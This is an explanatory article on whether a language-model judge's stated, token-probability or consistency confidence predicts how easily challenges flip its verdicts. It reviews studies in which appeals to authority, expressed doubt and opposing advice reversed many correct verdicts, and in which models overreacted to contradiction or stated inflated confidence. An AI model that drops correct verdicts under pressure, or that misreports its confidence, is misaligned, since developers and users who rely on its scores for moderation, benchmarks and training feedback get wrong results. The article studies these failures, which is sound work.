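# Does a language-model judge's stated confidence predict how easily its verdict is changed?

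## What confidence and susceptibility mean for a language-model judge

A language-model judge is a large language model that assesses someone else's work, for example by grading an answer, picking the better of two essays, or deciding whether a chatbot's reply broke a safety rule. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers use judges to score benchmarks, moderate content and produce the feedback that trains newer models. The judge's decision is called its verdict. Many pipelines record the judge's confidence with each verdict, accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person.

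Whether that works depends partly on how often confident verdicts are right, which researchers have studied at length. It also depends on whether the judge keeps a confident verdict when someone disputes it or offers advice. Bayes' rule gives some reason to expect a more confident judge to need better advice before it changes its verdict. But judges may not behave this way in practice, and any test of whether they do has to specify what it means by "confidence", because the word covers several different measurements.

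### What a judge does

Judges work in a few standard formats. In the pointwise format, the judge sees one text and returns a score or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In the pairwise format, it sees two texts and names the better one or scores both. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, showed the judge every pair twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a text for its position. Pairwise verdicts can also be graded. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave one of their judges five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

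*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairwise prompt that asks the judge for a choice, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation. Suppose the question is how many minutes there are in a week, and output (a) is 10,080 while output (b) is 10,800. The judge chooses (a) with a confidence of 95 and explains its choice with a line of multiplication. This is the baseline verdict, given before anyone tries to change it. A user then writes that a mathematician on the team prefers (b). If the judge switches to (b), the verdict has flipped, and the flip is harmful because (a) was right. The practical question is whether the judge's initial confidence could have helped predict the flip.

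### Three readings of confidence

That 95 is *stated confidence*, a number or a word such as "definitely" that the model writes to express how sure it is. Any model that produces text can supply it.

*Token-probability confidence* comes from inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might write next. Tian and colleagues took the logits for the two answer tokens, A and B, and turned them into probabilities:

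$$p(A)=\frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}},\qquad p(B)=\frac{e^{l_B}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}}$$

The judge's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. For example, if the logits are 2 for A and 0 for B, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.88.

The third reading, *consistency*, requires only repeated verdicts. Tian and colleagues asked the judge the same question ten times, took the majority answer as the verdict, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the ten answers would mostly be the same. Other researchers make trivial changes to the question's wording or swap the order of the answers. Radharapu and colleagues report that such methods usually take 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single verdict.

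The three often disagree. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn against treating stated and token-probability confidence as interchangeable, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two across 10 tasks and 30 models and found only weak agreement on individual cases.

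Part of the reason is that a token probability measures only how likely a token is, given all the text before it. If the judge has just written a paragraph that favours A, then "A" is nearly certain to come next, even if the reasoning in that paragraph is weak. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of responses and measured how widely its probability spread over the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 when the model wrote a brief explanation first. By the time the model gave its verdict, the probability no longer reflected doubt about which line of reasoning to follow. Consistency across repeated runs can still reflect that doubt, because the judge may reason differently each time.

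Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on ordinary question answering (not judging) and found that the three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, once calibrated, tracked correctness more closely. The link with commitment may be some reason to expect confidence to predict resistance, but the models were deciding whether to abstain when nobody had objected, which is different from keeping an answer after an objection.

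*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two accounts of where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model may only be putting its token probabilities into words, or it may be making a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) reads the evidence from openly available models as favouring the richer account, but concedes that nobody outside the companies can check it on closed models.

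Some disagreement comes from sloppy measurement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) requires that the stated score, the token score and the record of correctness all refer to the same answer. If the model gives an answer other than the reference answer, a researcher who reads the reference answer's token probability is comparing scores for two different answers.

Outside users of many current judges have only stated confidence and consistency to work with, because they can't get useful token probabilities. Hsiao lists which commercial interfaces return these probabilities, for models released up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini stopped returning them from 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 return none, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations and for at most five candidate tokens, compared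 with twenty for GPT-4o. Even when a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, does return a probability, it may be uninformative for the reason just given.

Losing access to token probabilities may matter less than it seems. Hsiao could still compare them with stated confidence on some GPT models. From GPT-5.2 onward, scores built from stated confidence held up better on subjective tasks than scores built from token probabilities. On older models, the scores built from token probabilities held up better.

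### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of all the verdicts it gives at 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts N verdicts into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

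$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m)-conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of verdicts in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, the ECE is zero if 90 are correct and 0.20 if 70 are.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The ability to separate the two cases is called discrimination, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly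 picked incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the verdicts rank by confidence, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged but makes a well-calibrated judge overconfident.

The models that Dai and Wang tested could be overconfident and still give confidence scores that helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, but its AUROC was still 0.79.

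A judge's confidence and susceptibility both depend on the questions it is given and on how they are measured. Radharapu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for judging. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.007 on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, and 0.263 on JudgeBench, a harder one. The error was low on RewardBench because the judge usually stated high confidence and was right most of the time there, not because it was better at recognizing when it might be wrong.

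How confidence is measured matters just as much. Tian and colleagues ran their judges on JudgeBench, where each pair holds one correct response and one subtly wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3% of pairs whether they took a single verdict or the majority of ten, but its calibration error was 18 percentage points by stated confidence and almost 35 by consistency. GPT-4o was poorly calibrated by all three measures used, with errors of 39 points by stated confidence, 47 by consistency and 45 by token probability. Consistency did better than stated confidence for a Qwen judge predicting human preferences, where Radharapu and colleagues found expected calibration errors of 0.083 and 0.194 respectively. Anyone who claims that judges are overconfident, or that their confidence predicts anything, therefore needs to state how confidence was measured.

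It is also unclear which confidence measure best predicts whether an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the measures on 50 hard science questions for one small GPT model. Consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a token-probability measure. With only 50 questions, those differences are within the margins of error.

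### Flips and susceptibility

Unlike the measures so far, the flip rate involves someone arguing with the judge. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) write z⁰ for the baseline verdict and zᶜ for the verdict after a challenge. A flip occurs when zᶜ differs from z⁰, and the flip rate is the share of verdicts that flip.

On a graded scale, researchers have to decide how far a score must move before the verdict counts as changed. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine judges by researchers at Meta, sets the threshold at two points on a five-point scale. A move from 4 to 2 is a flip, while a move from 4 to 3 is drift. A verdict that starts at 3 must reach 1 or 5 to count as a flip.

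Some verdicts move with no push at all, so a raw flip rate overstates the effect of the push. Susceptibility is what remains after subtracting the movement under a neutral control, a repeat or follow-up that carries no argument or pressure. With zⁿ for the verdict after the control:

$$\text{susceptibility}=\Pr(z^{c}\neq z^{0})-\Pr(z^{n}\neq z^{0})$$

Dutta and Moharir use "Persuasion Susceptibility" for the first term alone. The subtraction hardly matters in their experiment, because an exact repeat changed 2 of 200 verdicts and a neutral follow-up changed none. It can matter much more in *Jagged Judges*, where repeats, random strings added to the prompt and reordered arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 7% of its verdicts after a first challenge, but most of that is noise, because it changed only slightly fewer under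 those trivial alterations.

A perfectly calibrated judge can still change its verdicts easily. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 90 are right, so its calibration is perfect. Someone then challenges every verdict, and half of them flip regardless of whether they were correct. Of the 90 right verdicts, 45 stay right, and of the 10 wrong ones, 5 become right. Accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, and measuring calibration beforehand would not have revealed this risk.

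Good discrimination doesn't guarantee stable verdicts either. If the judge gives a second batch of 100 verdicts at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, it is still perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC across the two batches is 0.70, so its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. But if half of the second batch also flips when challenged, both batches end at 50 right out of 100, and the original confidence no longer separates right from wrong. A judge can also be badly calibrated and completely resistant, as when it reports 99% confidence on everything, is right 60% of the time and never changes a verdict.

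More generally, if a is the accuracy before the challenge, h the share of right verdicts that flip and g the share of wrong verdicts that flip, then for a two-way verdict

$$\text{accuracy afterwards}=a(1-h)+(1-a)\,g$$

Challenging a judge's verdicts leaves its accuracy, a, unchanged only if (1 − a)g = ah, where g is the rate at which wrong verdicts flip and h is the rate at which right ones do. At a = 0.9, wrong verdicts must flip at nine times the rate of right ones to keep accuracy steady. The more accurate the judge, the higher this ratio must be before challenges improve its accuracy.

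### What a proper test needs

To find out whether confidence predicts resistance, a researcher has to record the judge's confidence before the challenge and then report the flip rate at each confidence level. Overall averages can't show whether the two are related. A judge with a mean confidence of 89% and a flip rate of 40% might flip mostly on its least certain verdicts, or equally often at every confidence level. Confidence would help predict flips only in the first case.

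The neutral control has to run at each level too. Low-confidence verdicts are plausibly the ones that wobble by themselves, and that alone can create the appearance of a link. These invented figures show how:

| Stated confidence | Flips after a challenge | Flips after a neutral follow-up | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| 95 | 20% | 2% | 18 points |

Confident verdicts look twice as stable in the raw rates, but after the subtraction they are slightly easier to change under pressure. Confidence in this case predicts ordinary noise but does not predict resistance to pressure. An exact repeat is a weaker control than a neutral follow-up, since a model may treat any second question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

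Harmful and helpful flips need separate counts, because a judge that never changes its verdict never corrects a mistake either. In the main experiment of Dutta and Moharir, the baseline verdict matched the human preference in 68% of the cases with a human label. Wrong verdicts flipped more often than right ones (54% against 45%), but 64% of the flips were harmful because there were many more right verdicts to begin with. In a calibrated judge, the imbalance is worst at the highest confidence levels, where nearly every verdict is right and so nearly every flip is harmful.

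The spread of the confidence scores also matters. If a variable barely varies in the data, the data cannot show what it is related to, even when the relation is real. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. For example, height matters in basketball, but a study of players between 200 and 203 centimetres tall would be unlikely to show it.

The same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose the flip rate falls steadily with confidence, from 60% at a confidence of 0 to 20% at a confidence of 100. That relation is strong, but if the judge only reports 90 or 95, the expected flip rates are 24% and 22%. With 100 verdicts at each value, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, three times the difference itself. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 7,000 verdicts at each value.

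This problem arises in practice because most models use only a few different numbers. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, every stated confidence lay between 70 and 100, and many of the verdicts flipped anyway. They conclude that confidence cannot identify the unreliable verdicts. This seems fair as practical advice about the two judges they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, under that prompt, because a confidence filter can do little when no verdict scores low. The result is weaker evidence that confidence and resistance are unrelated, because a relation is harder to detect when the scores cover such a narrow range.

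Researchers can somewhat widen the range of confidence that judges report. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative reports than the usual 0 to 100 for every model they tried. Hsiao changed the judge's prompt to warn it that it had been overconfident in the past and to tell it to argue both sides before deciding. GPT-4.1 then rose from 54% to 87% on a measure where 100% means that the judge uses the whole scale evenly. Its calibration error fell from 11.2% to 4.4%, but its accuracy also fell by 2.4 points. The newest models lost little or no accuracy. Nobody argued with the judges in either study, so we don't know whether the better-spread numbers would also predict flips.

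## Advice of known accuracy: when confidence does predict a change of mind

Some of the best evidence that confidence can predict a change of mind comes from models answering questions rather than judging. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked a model a question with two possible answers, gave it advice from a second model and let it change its answer. They measured confidence from token probabilities rather than asking the model how sure it was. Both the task and this measure limit what the experiment can show about judges' stated confidence. Its great advantage is that the accuracy of the advice is known, so we can calculate how much weight the advice deserves.

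### The experiment

In the main tests, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. For Ban Pa Sak, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, a gap at which the model answered correctly about three-quarters of the time.

A second prompt gave Gemma advice from a fictional language model, said to be trained on the same dataset, with one of six stated accuracies from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers chose the advice to oppose Gemma's first answer, agree with it, or show only "xx" as a neutral control. In half of the conditions, they also replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". A language model's only record of an earlier turn is the text in the conversation, so this erased the answer completely, which is impossible with a human volunteer. The six accuracies, three kinds of advice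 and two ways of displaying the first answer made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions once in every condition.

Gemma's raw token probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers used *temperature scaling*, dividing the logits by 3.3 before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the confidence (from 0.88 to 0.65 for logits of 2 and 0) without changing how answers rank by confidence. Dividing by 3.3 gave the lowest calibration error on 40,000 separate questions, though that error was still 0.09. The AUROC was high, at 0.88. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.15. A model with the same accuracy that gave the same confidence every time would score 0.18 at best.

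### When advice should change an answer

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model has chosen B with confidence q, and an adviser with accuracy r picks A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − r. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which happens with probability r. The confidence that should remain in B is therefore

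$$P(B\mid \text{adviser picks }A)=\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r)+(1-q)\,r}$$

This falls below one half exactly when q is less than r, so with two options, opposing advice should change the answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence.

If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees with a model whose confidence starts at 0.90, the formula gives 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and the model should keep its answer. If the model starts at 0.60, the formula gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39, and it should switch. Agreement from the same adviser should raise 0.60 to 0.78 and should never cause a switch. An adviser with 50% accuracy should have no effect, whatever it recommends.

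The rule assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated and that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. The second assumption is questionable because the prompt described an adviser trained on exactly the same dataset, and two such models might well get the same cities wrong. Kumaran and colleagues used the adviser's stated accuracy as given.

### How confidence related to switching

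Gemma switched less often when its initial confidence was higher. A linear regression across all conditions, which accounted for the type of advice and whether the first answer was shown, had an R² of 0.96. Some of this relation is ordinary noise, since Gemma sometimes switched even when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice. The rate of these switches fell roughly linearly as confidence rose.

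Opposing advice produced a different shape. Kumaran and colleagues examined it with the first answer hidden, on 10,000 questions per condition, for advisers of 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy. Better advisers changed nearly every answer, which left no variation to explain. The curve that fitted best was a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

$$P=\frac{a}{1+e^{-b(x-c)}}$$

P is the probability of a switch and x is the initial confidence. The parameter a is the upper limit of the switch rate, and c is the confidence at which the rate is half of a. The steepness is set by b, which is negative when the curve falls. For example, if a is 1, b is −15 and c is 0.77, the switch rate is 82% at a confidence of 0.67, 50% at 0.77 and 18% at 0.87. The fitted values of b ranged from −11.8 to −18.5.

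The sigmoid had an R² of 0.96, against 0.69 for a straight line. These figures almost certainly describe averages over groups of at least 50 answers, so they don't mean that confidence predicts individual switches that well.

The threshold, where the switch rate crosses 50%, can be set beside the one from Bayes' rule:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma 3 12B mostly switched below |
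|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's thresholds rise with the adviser's accuracy, as they should, but they are all 26 to 32 points too high, much more than the 9-point calibration error could explain. When Gemma's confidence was 0.90 and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, it usually gave up its answer, whereas an ideal reasoner would have kept it.

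Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as abruptly resistant once its confidence passes the threshold. This fits the results with a 50% adviser. With a 70% adviser, however, the threshold is close to full confidence, and if a is close to 1, slopes in the fitted range imply that Gemma would still switch about a third of the time at full confidence. High confidence protected its answers from poor advisers much better than from moderately good ones.

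### The effect of a visible first answer

All those thresholds come from conditions in which Gemma could not see its first answer. It switched much less when it could. Averaged over every kind of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

Gemma never switched under the neutral control or after agreement when its answer was visible. When its answer was hidden, it almost never switched after agreement, so the averages imply that it switched about 12% of the time under the neutral control. Compared with the neutral control, opposing advice raised the switch rate by roughly 73 percentage points with the answer hidden and 39 points with it visible.

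Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer provided no new evidence about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, named for people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

They tested several other explanations, including that Gemma was simply copying the letter it saw. They gave it the trivial task of picking the even number out of two and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question.

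Another possible explanation for the gap was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could read the evidence as well as the earlier answer. The model still switched more often when the earlier answer was hidden (33.2%) than when it was shown (17.2%).

The gap disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. This could matter in a pipeline where one judge reviews another's verdict, because showing a judge the earlier verdict may make it less likely to switch only if that verdict is its own.

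It makes sense to call this attachment a bias when a model answers with a single letter, since it could work out the same letter again from the question. The attachment is less obviously a mistake when a model reasons at length, because its earlier answer may deserve some weight as a summary of work that is no longer in the conversation.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the amount Bayes' rule recommends, while agreement raised it by only 1.095 times the recommended amount. When the answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after the researchers removed the boost that comes from seeing the answer. These ratios are rough summaries because they are undefined for an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice should cause no change.

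The two biases can partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer ended on average 0.30 below the ideal level when that answer was hidden, and 0.09 above it when the answer was shown. A model can therefore look reasonably balanced when its first answer is shown, but far too easy to persuade when it is hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is specifically oversensitive to contradiction. It clearly overreacts, but some of the difference between opposing and supporting advice arises because confidence can't go above 1 or below 0. If the model starts at 0.80 and the adviser is 80% accurate, agreement should raise its confidence to 0.94. The most it can rise is to 1, which is 1.4 times the ideal increase. Opposition should lower its confidence to 0.50, but it could fall to zero, which is 2.7 times the ideal drop. A model that overreacted to all advice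 could therefore also show a higher ratio for opposing advice.

A separate regression avoids this ceiling by using a log-odds scale. With the answer hidden, opposing advice had a weight of 3.13 and supporting advice had a weight of 1.66. This only weakly supports the asymmetry, because the regression also rescaled the two kinds of advice differently.

Opposing advice contains both a disagreement and a specific alternative answer, and it is also unclear whether the disagreement is what changes the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two and found that, for short factual answers, the alternative answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Gemma may have switched to whichever answer the adviser named, with the disagreement itself having little effect.

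A formula in Kawada and Kellis (2026), *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, fits this reading. In the formula, a model raises the probability of each possible answer to a power w, then adds a push toward the answer someone has proposed. A Bayesian reasoner has a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, all nine models tested had a w between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own prior beliefs too little weight.

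For example, a confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. With a w of 0.4, the odds shrink to 2.4 to 1, and the model behaves as if its confidence were 0.71. If a 70% adviser then disagrees, the model's confidence falls to 0.51, whereas Bayes' rule would give 0.79. A low w can't explain everything Gemma did, because on its own it would never make a model follow a 50% adviser. Something else must also have pushed Gemma toward the named answer.

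Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models and eight kinds of problem, including genetics and quantum mechanics. Models were more likely to adopt a proposed answer if they had given it more probability beforehand. When a question has only two options, this means that less confident answers are easier to change, so the basic relation holds well beyond Gemma and questions about city latitudes.

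### Other models and other questions

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude test on three more models. They gave the two OpenAI models harder options, because those models would otherwise have been right too often. The table shows switch rates under opposing advice and how much the models overreacted when their first answer was hidden.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer shown | Drop in confidence relative to Bayes' rule |
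|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also switched answers less often when they were more confident (R² = 0.92 and 0.78, respectively). Token probabilities weren't available for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the experiment can't show whether its confidence predicted switching. The model did switch less often when its answer was visible.

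GPT-4o is the important exception in the table. Showing it its own answer removed nearly all of its random switching but did little to stop it from following an adviser. Under the neutral control, it switched 35.2% of the time with its answer hidden and 0.7% with it shown. After subtracting these rates, its susceptibility is about 53 points with the answer hidden and 83 points with it shown. GPT-4o was also one of the two judges that Dutta and Moharir challenged.

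A DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters didn't follow the pattern. It scored near chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It switched more often after agreement (47.2%) than after opposition (33.7%), which makes no sense as a response to advice. Its confidence still correlated weakly with switching (−0.11), but that may only be because uncertain answers tend to change regardless of the advice.

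The researchers also tested Gemma 3 12B on questions that weren't about latitudes. They fitted a statistical model to its behaviour on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that they turned into four-way multiple choice. The model's predictors were initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. Without refitting, the statistical model also closely matched Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems. A version of the study, by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others, has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and its abstract reports the same two biases.

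Work on newer models supports the relation but also shows its limits. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven frontier models by replaying the same answer with and without a line of pushback. The pushback had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided. Yet in the most affected models, about half the total effect came from questions they had answered with certainty. This can happen when certain answers far outnumber uncertain ones. If 10% of 800 certain answers flip and 40% of 200 uncertain ones do, each group contributes 80 flips, and a pipeline that rechecked only the uncertain answers would miss half the flips.

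### From answers to verdicts

A pairwise judge also chooses between two options, so the Bayesian rule applies to it directly. The rule applies less directly to a judge that gives a score from 1 to 5, because with more than two options the right response depends on how plausible the judge found the specific alternative, as well as on its confidence in its own choice.

For example, suppose a model has four options and 0.50 confidence in its choice, and an adviser with 60% accuracy spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The model should switch if the adviser proposes an option to which the model gave a probability of 0.40, but not if the adviser proposes one to which it gave 0.05. The model's confidence in its choice is 0.50 in both cases, so confidence alone can't determine whether it should switch.

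Real disputes also rarely come with an accurate percentage for how often the adviser is right. A judge is more likely to get a description of the person who disagrees, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that such descriptions strongly affect whose advice models follow. When a human and another language model gave conflicting advice, models that changed their answers moved toward the human in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, if the prompt called the human an expert. If it called the human a friend, they did so in 28% to 40% of cases. A confidence threshold measured with one kind of adviser may be wrong for another.

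Some evidence comes from judging itself. In 2026 work summarized in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), Temkit found that positive or negative earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgments of the same item across 12 models, mostly on items where the model was uncertain. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined judges that could see a previous score and found a threshold-like response in their token probabilities, most clearly in GPT-4.1 and partly in a small Llama model. This resembles the steep curve in Gemma, although a previous score is not the same as advice from someone who disagrees.

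Judges may differ too much for one threshold to work for all of them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some judges gave identical answers higher ratings when they saw what other agents had written, while others gave them lower ratings.

Token-probability confidence may also be less informative for a complicated verdict than for a latitude. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between two answer logits behaves like a measure of the evidence for each option. It did on simple visual comparisons, where, for example, a larger gap meant the answer was more likely to be right even among images of equal difficulty. On complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness but didn't show the full pattern expected of such a measure. Deciding which of two essays is better is probably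 closer to the complex task.

Going from token probabilities to stated confidence is even harder. Kumaran did find a link between stated confidence and commitment, and it remained after he removed everything stated confidence shared with token probabilities. Stated confidence might therefore carry extra information about resistance. But on one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, which left almost no variation to use for prediction.

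Reported confidence also falls in a narrow range in debates between models. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured confidence before agents saw each other's answers. Explicit confidence averaged 97.4 for agents that later kept their answers and 96.7 for those that simply adopted a peer's. Implicit confidence averaged 88.6 and 85.8, a small difference given that individual scores typically varied by about 20 points. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to help much in predicting which answers will change.

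Models can also change their answers after stating very high confidence. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted incorrect suggestions better on questions they usually got right, but it also cites a case in which GPT-4 switched its answer after stating 98.9% confidence.

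## Challenges after the verdict: high confidence and frequent reversals

Dutta and Moharir studied judges that state their confidence and then face an objection. The two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each compared 100 pairs of responses from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two collections of user requests that developers use to rank chatbots. The judges stated their confidence in each verdict on a scale from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 89 and was never below 70.

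### The challenges and the controls

The researchers then went back to the 200 verdicts. As controls, they repeated the original question or sent a neutral follow-up. In the main test, they argued for whichever response the judge had rejected by expressing doubt about the verdict, appealing to an authority, or claiming to have evidence.

The challenges flipped 49% of verdicts, while the controls changed almost none. Appeals to authority were the most effective, at 74%. If the researchers used all three kinds of challenge equally often, the other two, doubt and evidence, averaged about 37%.

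The controls show that these judges don't change their verdicts every time someone asks again. But they don't show that the verdicts were firm, because Dutta and Moharir ran the judges at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a judge that only slightly prefers response A picks it nearly every time, even though a mild challenge might change its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests how much instability this setting can hide. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same pairs repeatedly, its flip rates on ten questions ranged from 0% to 46% and averaged 23%.

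Of the flips that could be checked against a human label, 64% were harmful. After an appeal to authority, agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. This is slightly better than the roughly 42% that would have resulted if 74% of verdicts had flipped regardless of whether they were right.

Some of this harm comes from the test's design, because the challenger always opposes the judge. The challenger is therefore right only when the judge is wrong, which here was about a third of the time. Given this information, a judge should have ignored every challenge, but no single conversation contained it.

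### Does high stated confidence protect a verdict?

So many verdicts with high confidence scores flipped that a high score clearly doesn't mean a verdict will hold up when challenged. For the reasons given earlier, the overall flip rate doesn't show whether a verdict at 95 is less likely to flip than one at 75.

The averages limit how much a high score can have protected a verdict from reversal. Since no score can exceed 100, a mean score of 89 is possible only if at least 45% of verdicts scored above 80. Only 26% of verdicts survived an appeal to authority. Even if every survivor scored above 80, at least 19% of all verdicts scored above 80 and still flipped, which is about four in ten of that group. A pipeline that accepted every verdict above 80 would therefore have accepted many that an appeal to authority could reverse.

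The same calculation doesn't show whether a stricter threshold of 85 would have worked. At least 27% of verdicts must have scored above 85, and nearly all of the 26% that survived could have been among them.

The judges were also overconfident, stating an average confidence of 89% but agreeing with people only 67% of the time. Under the Bayesian rule from the latitude experiment, an independent adviser who is right 75% of the time should overturn a verdict held with 67% confidence but not one held with 89%. It could therefore be reasonable for judges this unreliable to change some verdicts, even though their stated confidence suggests they should not. People also disagree about which chatbot response is better, so human preference is an imperfect standard of correctness, but it would have to be a very poor one to explain the whole 22-point gap.

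### Stated confidence after a flip

When the judges flipped, they usually stated lower confidence in the new verdict than in the old one. The average drop was 4.9 points, and confidence fell in 81% of flips. Appeals to authority produced the largest drop, 7.1 points, which took the mean from 89 to 82. Confidence fell in 95% of the flips these appeals caused.

Suppose a judge prefers A with a confidence of 89 and then, after a challenge, prefers B with a confidence of 82. The number dropped by only seven points, but it now refers to the opposite verdict. If we read these numbers as probabilities, the judge's belief in A has fallen from 0.89 to 0.18, and the odds have moved from about 8 to 1 for A to about 4.6 to 1 for B. An ideal reasoner would move that far only if the adviser were right about 97% of the time. An unsupported appeal to authority doesn't deserve that much weight, at least if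 the judge's stated confidence reflects what it believes.

It may be a mistake to read these confidence scores so literally, because models tend to reuse a few high numbers, as Dai and Wang found. A score of 82 may indicate only slightly more hesitation than a judge's usual score. Either way, a pipeline that recorded only the final verdict and accepted any score above 80 would accept the average reversed verdict.

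The drop in confidence might still be a useful warning sign in a pipeline that records confidence before and after a challenge, but only if the drop is clearly larger when a verdict flips than when it survives the same challenge. Because the drop appears only after a challenge, it cannot help a developer decide in advance which verdicts to trust.

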